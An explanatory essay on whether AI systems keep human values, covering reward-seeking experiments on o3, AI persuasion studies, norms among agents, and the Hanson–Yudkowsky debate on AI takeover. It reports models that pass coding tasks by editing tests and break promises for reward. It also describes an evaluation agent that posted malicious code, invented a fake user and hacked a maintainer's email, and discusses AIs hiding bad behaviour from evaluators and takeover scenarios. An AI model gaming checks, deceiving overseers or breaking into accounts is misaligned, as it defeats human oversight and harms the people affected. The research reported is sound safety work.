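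A model that does what its developers want behaves just like one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained copies of a model on thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts about what the grader likes and what somebody else likes. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones, and another copy the reverse. If both copies then write code in the style they learned the grader prefers, the model is a reward-seeker.

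Højmark and colleagues first tried this on models they had trained to please one party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from four stages of reinforcement learning. As training progressed, the code the models wrote increasingly followed the grader's preferences. It changed much less when the documents set users' preferences against those of company leaders and left the grader out, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to authority.

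One test of honesty required a model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

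The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of the documents, so the 9% figure is more informative. It shows that the model could keep its word and nearly always did when it expected a reward for honesty. A model that is honest for this reason might stop being honest when it no longer expects to be graded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

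Rewarding models for cheating seems to make them adapt their work more to the grader's supposed preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks, which they learned to pass by editing the tests. In one model, the average effect of those preferences on a feature of coding style rose from 33 percentage points to 86, while in the other it rose only from 2 to 15.

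The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and doesn't describe the version OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many adjustments to make the method work reliably. It is therefore still unclear how common reward-seeking is.

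### Why some traits spread in training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts, among other things, that for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as working out what the grader will reward.

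A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in one attempt out of a thousand, and this helps enough that each round of training raises the odds of it doing so by 1%. After about 700 rounds, the model will think about its grader in half of its attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a group that grows slightly faster than the rest of an economy. Now suppose the training alternates among a hundred kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets stronger in one round out of a hundred, while thinking about the grader can get stronger in every round.

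This resembles the selection among AIs that Hendrycks described, but it happens within a single training run. It suggests that reward-seeking could become more common in later systems if companies train them on more kinds of task. But the same selection would favour honesty if graders reliably rewarded it on every task.

In 2026 OpenAI tested something close to this by rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from fields including health, science and education. The models improved on dozens of other tests of good behaviour, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. They reproduced the main results on a small OpenAI model but found much weaker effects on others, probably because their training data was not good enough and the newer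 models had less room to improve. Applying Højmark's method to models trained this way would be useful, since their improved behaviour might depend on what they expect graders to reward.

An AI's values would also have to persist when AIs help to train their successors. Researchers have tested this with series of models in which each learned from the outputs of the one before. With two of the three training methods, an initial trait such as flattery mostly faded or stayed the same. In the rare cases where it grew, the models usually also became less coherent. These results are mildly reassuring about runaway value drift, but good traits could fade in the same way unless developers kept renewing them.

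### Effects on users' opinions

Current AI can clearly change people's minds when used to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at first. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

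People's views of well-known politicians seem harder to change. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports that before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points out of 100. Values are probably even harder to change, though neither experiment measured them.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, found that after a short conversation with an AI, people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had named fell by about 20%, and the drop showed no sign of fading two months later. AI can also persuade people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose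 writing assistant made suggestions favouring one side became more likely to support that side, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards.

The long-run effect depends on whether the shift keeps fading after the first month or two. Suppose a conversation moves somebody by 10 points and 4 of those points remain a month later. If the shift keeps fading at that rate, monthly conversations would never move the person by more than about 17 points. If the remaining 4 points are permanent, a year of monthly conversations could move the person by almost 50. To tell which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to follow regular users for years and compare them with similar people who did not use AI.

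People can hand over their judgement to AI even in everyday conversations, most of which involve no attempt to persuade. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of this. About one in 2,100 carried a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's value judgements, for example by declaring who was in the wrong in a relationship when the user should have decided. A severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality was more common, at about one in 1,300. At the lower rate, somebody who had ten conversations a week would encounter a severe risk to their value judgements about once every four years, but an assistant that handled 100 million conversations a day would have almost 50,000 such conversations daily.

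Users also gave higher ratings to conversations that carried these risks, so companies that train their models on user ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. Bulldogs are an example of the same weakness in selection by buyers. But the analysis could identify only the potential for harm, because conversations rarely show what users later believed or did.

### Whether writing and ideas become more alike

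AI can help individuals while making a group's work less varied. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with access to ideas from AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

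In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from an AI. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans' and saved the Americans more time than the Indians.

Both experiments measured what people wrote in a single session, so they don't show that anyone's tastes or beliefs changed. Later models could also offer different ideas to different users, which would reduce the effect. But Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences were becoming more alike. If most people relied on a few such models, AI would further reduce the cultural variety that Hanson considers necessary for norms to stay useful.

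### Norms among AI agents

AIs that work together may also develop norms that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language models play a naming game. In each round, two models from a group each picked a name from a list and earned points if the names matched. Each model had access only to its own recent games and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, a single name usually spread through the whole group.

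Groups also tended to settle on certain names even when individual models had shown no preference for them at the start. The bias came from the interactions, so testing the models one at a time would not have revealed it. Once a group had settled on a name, a large enough minority that always used a different one could make the rest switch. The size of the minority needed varied greatly between models.

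Changing an arbitrary name has no real consequences, and people could easily reset these groups. A norm about how much to tell human clients, or which instructions to ignore, would matter more, and the agents' training might make them resist it. The experiment therefore shows that norms can form among AIs without anyone choosing them, but it doesn't show that harmful norms will form. If later systems have millions of agents that deal mainly with one another, developers would need to test whole groups over long periods and check whether a few badly behaved members could change what the rest treat as normal.

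## How these views differ from the fear of an AI takeover

Tests on AI systems help only while developers can still fix the problems they find. People who fear an AI takeover think developers could soon lose that ability, because an AI with the wrong goals might become too capable for anyone to stop. Hanson has argued against this view since 2008. He expects our descendants, including machines, to end up with values very different from ours, but he thinks much the same would happen without AI.

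### Why some people expect a takeover

The best-known statement of the view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that shaping a mind for one purpose does not determine what it will want. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, yet people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a company could train an AI to be helpful and end up with one that wanted something only loosely related to helping. The AI might obey while it was weak, then pursue that other goal once it was powerful.

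Few such goals would leave room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares think hardly any AI would care about happy, free people unless somebody had worked out how to make it care, just as hardly any alien species would care whether every home contained a large prime number of stones. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025), a review of their book, quotes their remark that looking after humans would not be the "most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes". The AI would have reason to get rid of people even if it did not hate them, because they would be using energy and materials it could use for its own goals, and some of them might try to switch it off.

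Christiano described a slow loss of influence in 2019, but he now also warns of a takeover. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of one within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that even the American president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He puts the chance at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

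Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that companies would build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within that year if they did not slow down. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply that he thinks the chance it would do so, once built, is about 30% or more. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control, and hopes that AIs will help find a better one.

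These numbers are judgements, not calculations, but Christiano is well placed to make them. He helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he now warns that it rewards high scores rather than real help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his main example. The UK AI Security Institute gave an agent based on Claude a challenge, and the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for the change. It also hacked the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that an AI will sometimes lie and break into accounts to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that AIs want power for their own purposes, since the Institute had set the task.

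People might also fail to act together against an AI trying to escape control. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's argument that such an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

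Gradual disempowerment could leave people just as powerless without any AI revolt. The table compares both views with Hanson's.

| | Takeover view | Gradual disempowerment | Hanson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How change happens | An AI with goals that nobody intended defeats everyone who could stop it | Firms and governments replace people with machines, then stop needing people | Competition shapes each new generation, human or machine |
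| What is lost | Human control, probably many or all human lives, and perhaps everything of value | Most people's influence, and later perhaps their income and safety | Many present-day values, though successors inherit much from us |
| How fast | Hours or weeks in Yudkowsky's 2008 account, and possibly within three years in Christiano's warning | Years or decades | A few years or less for the economy to double, and many generations for values to become very strange |
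| What to do | Slow or stop development until people can control what AIs want | Tax machines, keep human oversight, give citizens their own AI advisers | Share one system of law and property with AIs, and let descendants change |

### The 2008 debate about a single runaway project

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about this at length on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in late 2008, and debated it live in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the exchange (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for the outcome he expected, in which an AI that could improve its own design would become far more intelligent than anything else in the world within weeks or even hours. It might begin as a single machine in somebody's basement. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but of the whole economy together, with AI projects buying and copying one another's improvements.

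One AI's values would matter most if a single project outgrew the rest of the world. That AI's goals would then determine the future, and its developers would have to get them right the first time. If thousands of projects grew together, none could ignore the others, and customers, rivals and courts would still influence how AIs behaved.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson could be proved right about foom until it happened or plainly failed to, but both made smaller predictions that could be tested sooner. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written in about 2023, scored the predictions in 700 pages of their debate. Yudkowsky did better on two points. Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project to build AI by typing in millions of facts by hand, which Yudkowsky rightly considered hopeless. Hanson also thought brain emulations were slightly more likely to arrive before AI, while Yudkowsky thought AI was more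 likely to come first.

Hanson predicted more accurately how AI would develop. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to be so different from one another that an improvement to one would be little use to the others. Hanson correctly expected designs to converge, as they had for cars and other inventions. Nearly all leading models now use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with text, speech and images. Yudkowsky also thought that clever algorithms mattered much more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be able to run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. But progress from 2012 onward depended on enormous increases in computing power.

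Hanson also thought AIs would need much of the knowledge that people had accumulated, while Yudkowsky thought an AI with a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying a single human game, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But the most general AI systems learned from a large fraction of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better.

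Hanson has a slight overall lead in the scoring, but the scoring stops in 2023. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so part of the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described exists. It runs in several companies at once and in huge data centres, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Christiano's current worries have elements of both accounts. He fears a rapid intelligence explosion, but he also wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through the explosion. Such a theft would spread improvements between projects, as Hanson predicted, although he expected them to spread through trade.

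A growth spurt shared by many projects would not rule out a takeover, either. If every company trains its AIs in similar ways, the same flaw could appear in all of them, and AIs from different companies might cooperate more easily with one another than with humans. Hanson could therefore be right about how AI spreads but wrong about how safe it is. As of 2023, he put the chance of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%, though they meant slightly different things by "doom".

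### Whether the argument proves too much

Hanson's other objection would apply even if a single AI could outgrow the world. In 2012 he commented on a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the risks of an intelligence explosion. They feared that machines might become so capable that we would have nothing to offer them, and might incidentally destroy what we value unless somebody had programmed them to preserve it. Hanson repeated their warning but replaced "machines" with "descendants". The full comment is in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, a later post by Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky.

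The warning still makes sense after the substitution, which was Hanson's point. Human power has grown at an increasing rate, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. People therefore live to see more change than their ancestors did, and more of them live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. The conflict is much the same whether those generations are machines or people.

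In his 2025 review, Hanson applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that we can't predict what an AI will want after training and further growth, that it will be much more powerful than we are, and that it will therefore probably kill us. Hanson replies that we can't predict what our distant human descendants will want either, so the same argument would show that they too would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker. Since hardly anybody believes this about descendants in general, he concludes that the argument "prove[s] way too much".

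He also doubts three of its claims:

- **That joy is rare among possible minds.** Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy, but only if somebody carefully designed it to. Hanson thinks joy is probably common.
- **That training tells us nothing about what a mind will later want.** Hanson thinks it tells us something.
- **That people can influence AIs only at the start.** Hanson thinks there could be a long period in which we see how AIs behave and reward the ones we like.

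Nobody can yet settle the first claim, because nobody has a reliable test for joy in a machine. Commenters debated the second below a copy of Hanson's review. Falk Lieder argued that our taste for sucralose was predictable. He reasoned that any creature with limited brainpower relies on simple cues, such as sweetness, to recognise things that usually help it, and something new can trigger the same response by accident. Developers could look for similar weaknesses in an AI before releasing it. Erich Grunewald replied that this explains sweeteners but not peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasteries. Developers who followed Lieder's approach might know to expect surprises but be unable to predict which ones.

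Both seem right, and Hanson's argument requires only modest predictability. The models tested so far show many recognisably human values, although some also learn to behave well mainly when they expect a reward.

The third doubt matters most, because a developer who can keep correcting an AI does not have to predict exactly what it will want. But correction works only if the AI's faults show in its behaviour. As Gibbs reports, Christiano warned in Toronto that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Rewarding good behaviour for a long time would then teach some AIs to hide bad behaviour until they were strong enough not to care about the reward.

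### The replies: strange minds, speed and weapons

Hanson's substitution works only if AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Bensinger replied that we could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but nobody would think we should treat it as one. He also rejected the idea that controlling an AI's values is like brainwashing. If developers can build either an AI that is friendly to people or one that is not, they determine its values whichever they choose, and building the unfriendly one without considering its values would not give it any more freedom.

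This argument is convincing for the first AIs, which have no values until somebody trains them, but less convincing for the distant future. If developers also tried to fix the values of every later generation, they would be overruling minds that had views of their own, and Hanson's comparison with parents would be stronger.

Another reader of the 2012 comment said that Hanson underestimated how many kinds of mind are possible, because people disagree about gods and about whom they may kill, but not about whether to turn the whole Earth and everyone on it into computers. The reader added that humans do not usually have both the power and the wish to exterminate their ancestors. But humans have often killed or displaced other peoples, as farmers did to many foragers, so shared biology gives little protection to people who are not family. Hanson replies that culture makes humans very pliable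 too, and that he sees much less difference between humans and AIs in this respect than his critics do.

Hanson made the same case in recorded conversations that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested that people have core values, such as experiencing happiness, that have changed little despite surface changes. Hanson said that ancient people did not care much about happiness compared with us, and that we are bad at telling our deepest goals from the things we want only as a means to them. Grace answered that she would still see no value in a world where a process without any experience merely made a number in a ledger go up.

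Hanson then proposed giving every AI conscious experience. He thought that if customers cared about this as Grace did, they might pay at least 5% more for a conscious cook or driver, and companies would supply one. Grace doubted that shoppers would think about the long-term ethics, and suspected that some would prefer a servant who felt nothing. Her doubt seems well founded, because a buyer can check only whether a machine *seems* to enjoy its work, and a convincing imitation might be cheaper.

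The writer Zvi Mowshowitz distinguished humans from AIs differently, by whether he could come to approve of the direction in which they developed. He thought humans had usually met this test, but he did not expect an arbitrary AI to. He thought that most people from the past, given time to reflect, would approve of most of our values, and said he would be mostly content with a galaxy that held the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson listed changes that many people from the past would hate, such as the neglect of their gods, elders and family lines. Mowshowitz replied that the old customs had mostly served practical purposes.

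The speed of the change also matters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that people might accept a change of 1% in each generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very different, but would see a sudden takeover as an alien invasion. One reason he gave was that a sudden takeover would give us far less opportunity to influence whatever replaced us.

In his review, Hanson answers that human culture also changes fast, and that he is not sure why he should care about clock time rather than the number of events that the important creatures experience. That might be sensible for comparing two distant civilisations, but it does not help the people alive during the change. If AIs thought a thousand times faster than we do, as Hanson expects of ems, a mistake that our great-grandchildren could otherwise have noticed and corrected would become permanent before the next election.

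The "proves too much" argument therefore succeeds against the claim that *only* AI threatens our values in the long run, but it leaves open whether AI is more dangerous than other descendants. Our grandchildren grow up among us and need our help for years. Unlike them, an AI might become a thousand times more capable than everyone else while we are still alive.

### Law or values

Hanson wants people to rely on institutions rather than on control of what AIs want. In *Prefer Law to Values* he compares the arrival of vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they need neighbours who respect their property, but those neighbours don't have to share their religion or taste in music. He thinks that if robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves, our savings could buy us a comfortable place in a very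 rich and strange world.

Much of the argument depends on the same rules protecting both human and robot property. But robots could respect one another's property and not ours, much as European colonists took land from the peoples they conquered while respecting one another's claims.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when an AI would gain by robbing people. Its author at first thought that law would protect us only while AIs were about as weak as we are, but later came to agree partly with Hanson. Suppose a piece of land would produce $1,000 a year for an AI and $100 a year for its human owner. An AI with no concern for the owner gains from taking the land if the theft costs less than $900 a year. As AIs improve, they could produce more from the land while the owner still produced $100, so people stay safe only if the cost of stealing keeps rising too. That cost might keep rising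 if other AIs punished thieves or refused to trade with them.

That protection needs many AIs, with none strong enough to defy the rest, so the dispute about law depends on who was right in the 2008 debate. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one AI would be stronger than every court and police force, and would obey the law only if it wanted to. Hanson's scenario gives even an AI with very strange goals a reason to obey. He told Mowshowitz that humans are not well aligned with one another either, so we make people compete and check up on them, and he expected this to work about as well for AIs.

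He calls the alternative "value totalitarianism". Its supporters would give up growth in ability until they were sure of controlling what their descendants care about, much as political totalitarians give up economic growth to prevent unwanted political change. In the 2012 comment, he said that this would require an early and efficient kind of AI whose goals people could inspect and set. Either every team would have to choose good goals, or the first team to succeed would have to choose them and then stop all the others. He doubted that this was possible and feared the power that anyone would need to attempt it, but he conceded that it deserved to be among the options.

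Bensinger said he was confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon would reject this description of their position. Someone can want to know what a machine will do before giving it power over everybody without wanting to control every later thought in the universe. But some people who fear a takeover would accept some of the dangers of control. According to Lantz, Hanson warned Mowshowitz that managing humanity's evolution would take some form of global government, with enormous dangers, and Mowshowitz said he would accept that to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good.

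Rather than an AI takeover, Hanson most fears that humanity might become so afraid of change that it coordinates to prevent it, never leaves the solar system, and slowly decays. He believes that near-term AIs are fairly easy to align well enough and that nobody can guarantee what their distant successors will want, so delay looks pointless to him. But even if he is right about the distant future, a ten-year pause that let developers make the first AIs honest would greatly benefit the people living with them.

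### A sceptic of a different kind

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the takeover view but does not share Hanson's expectation of enormous change. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because they are in the way of its factories. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

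In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker doubts an AI takeover mainly because being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. He argues that humans have both traits because natural selection is competitive, but that engineers could build an intelligent machine without a desire to dominate. Geoffrey Hinton uses nearly the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. Field quotes him as saying that being intelligent and wanting what *we* want are "two very different things". The premise supports neither conclusion on its own, since an intelligent machine could have few goals or terrible ones.

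Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on a machine enjoying power, because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for nearly any ambitious goal. Pinker's point is therefore more reassuring about AIs that answer questions than about agents that companies train to pursue difficult goals for days. The agent that invented a second user to win an argument, for example, probably did so without any desire to dominate.

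### How much risk growth could justify

Machine intelligence might bring both explosive growth and extinction, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses two simple models to work out how large a risk would be worth taking. In the first, which uses illustrative numbers, an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people run it, but each year brings a 1% chance that it kills everybody.

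The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. It makes sense to keep running the AI while

value of a year of life, in years of consumption < growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

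With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10, so people should keep the AI running until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption. With a 2% risk, the right-hand side is 5, which is already less than 6, so they should never switch it on.

How soon they reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

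In the second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
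| Infinite consumption immediately, and lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would add little to it. With γ at 2, the average American today has already reached six-sevenths of that ceiling. The model sets no such ceiling on the value of a longer life, so an AI that raised life expectancy from 100 to 200 years could justify a much larger gamble.

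Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, and γ is 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also doubles life expectancy, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure depends on an odd feature of the model, in which longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. When Jones instead assumed a fixed number of births each year in a world that lasts 10,000 years, the acceptable risk was close to 50%.

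Christiano's 50% estimate is above every limit in the table for γ of 2 or 3. But he was estimating the chance of a takeover, which some or most people might survive, while Jones counts only extinction. His model also treats everyone's death as a complete loss. Someone who valued a world of machine successors half as much as a flourishing human one could accept twice the risk, so part of Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky would remain even if they agreed on the probabilities.

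Jones points out that waiting could be better than either using AI now or giving it up, if safety research lowered the risk in the meantime. By a rough calculation from his formulas, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 3%, assuming that γ is 2, that AI could make consumption infinite and that it would not affect life expectancy. The delay would do more harm if AI could also save people who would die during it.

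These models do not account for gradual disempowerment. People's wellbeing in them depends only on how much they consume and how long they live, so a rich, long-lived population that had lost all its influence would count as a complete success.

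## Whether people should want their values to last

Many people would object to a future in which everyone was rich but powerless. Forecasting can't settle whether they are right, because someone who knew exactly what our successors would be like would still have to decide whether to welcome them. Hanson thinks we should welcome them and let them choose what to become.

### The mind-children argument

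Hanson makes his case in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay from 2023 that takes its phrase from Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. A person's "genes", in a broad sense, are whatever parts of that person shape their own and their descendants' behaviour. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than in DNA.
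2. People are giving AIs many of these cultural genes, such as love, laughter, music, law and curiosity, because they want AIs to share their world. AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build.
3. AIs are therefore our descendants.
4. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even descendants who differ greatly from them.
5. People who want to fight AIs because they are strange are therefore making an evolutionary mistake, and should leave them free to adapt and choose.

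The tests on current models partly support the second step. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is much weaker because, as with maladaptive norms, what natural selection disfavours need not be bad. Couples who use contraception, for example, are not making a mistake.

Even by natural selection's standard, the argument doesn't show that we should leave AIs free to form their own values. By that standard, parents do better when more of their traits survive. If culture is what we pass on, an AI that carries most of our culture is a better descendant than one that carries a little of it. So the argument seems to support taking great care over what AIs value at least as well as it supports leaving them free.

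Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber and kill those who stayed behind. He thinks this is a mistake because there are no space settlers yet, and everyone's descendants could be among them. He allows that taking sides could make sense once both groups exist, or for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space. These exceptions are large, since nearly everybody's children would be less suited than AIs to an economy run by machines. Unlike settlers on Mars, the first powerful AIs might also have a use for Earth's farmland and power stations.

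### Carlsmith's test of the argument

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), separates Hanson's factual claims from his moral one. People who fear an AI takeover are more afraid of future AIs than of future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill and steal, and more likely to want things that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that this greater fear of AIs is only prejudice against outsiders, which he calls "othering" the AIs.

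Carlsmith first points out that fear of difference is sometimes sensible. If Bob differs from you by enjoying murder, you have good reason to keep power away from him. People like Yudkowsky also don't object to minds made of silicon, since they generally care about the welfare of any AI that can be happy.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too little for the first of his two factual claims, that AIs will be much like us. Training an AI to fit into the human economy does not guarantee that it has human values, and laws that protect people may not hold once AIs have most of the power. One reader thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's point, that AIs need not act as one group. Clever people, for example, could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a team. Another answered that if few AIs were reliably aligned, the result might look much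 the same to us whether or not they were united.

The second claim is that future humans will be very unlike us even without AI. Carlsmith doubts that the difference would be as great as Hanson thinks. But if our human descendants would create a world that we would find worthless even after careful thought, he argues, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to influence them too. Hanson's comparison between AIs and humans would then justify more control, although he wanted to argue for less.

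Hanson usually argues that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't determine our values. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad to have been given the values it has. If we accidentally filled the future with beings devoted to causing suffering, they would be glad too. A better test is whether the *Greeks* would be glad, if they thought it over. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflection, and it is unclear why we should want as little control over future values as they had.

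Hanson could appeal to fairness instead. We benefited from the freedom to develop our own values, so perhaps we owe our successors the same freedom. This seems a better argument, but it supports restraint in shaping their values rather than indifference to what they value. For example, parents who think their children should be free to choose a religion still teach them not to torture animals.

How the influence works also matters. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But Carlsmith adds that current AI training does not create a mind from scratch in this way and raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. He later wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*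 (2025) that his new job at Anthropic would be to help design its AI's character.

### What people might want to keep

Views about who should inherit the future fall into three broad groups, though many people hold a mixture.

| Position | What has to last | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the future human | People's control over their lives and institutions | It may require permanent limits on AI, and would be unjust if AIs mattered morally |
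| Accept worthy successors | Consciousness, wellbeing or our deeper values, in any kind of body | Nobody can yet check whether a machine has them |
| Accept whatever adapts | Nothing in particular | Surviving does not make something good |

Leading AI companies now publicly endorse human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Five days earlier, Amodei had called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and had written that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

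Amodei was responding to Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), which described a common view inside Anthropic that superintelligent systems should take over some decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts Amodei's denial, partly because other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. But Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found it consistent with all of Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz thinks the problem is that no company knows how to build superintelligence and stay in charge of it. Not building it is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being as bad or worse.

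Handing over control is different from dying out, since AIs could govern while people lived on in comfort. Some people also expect a handover without wanting one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI developer who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and feared extinction more. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share an "intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

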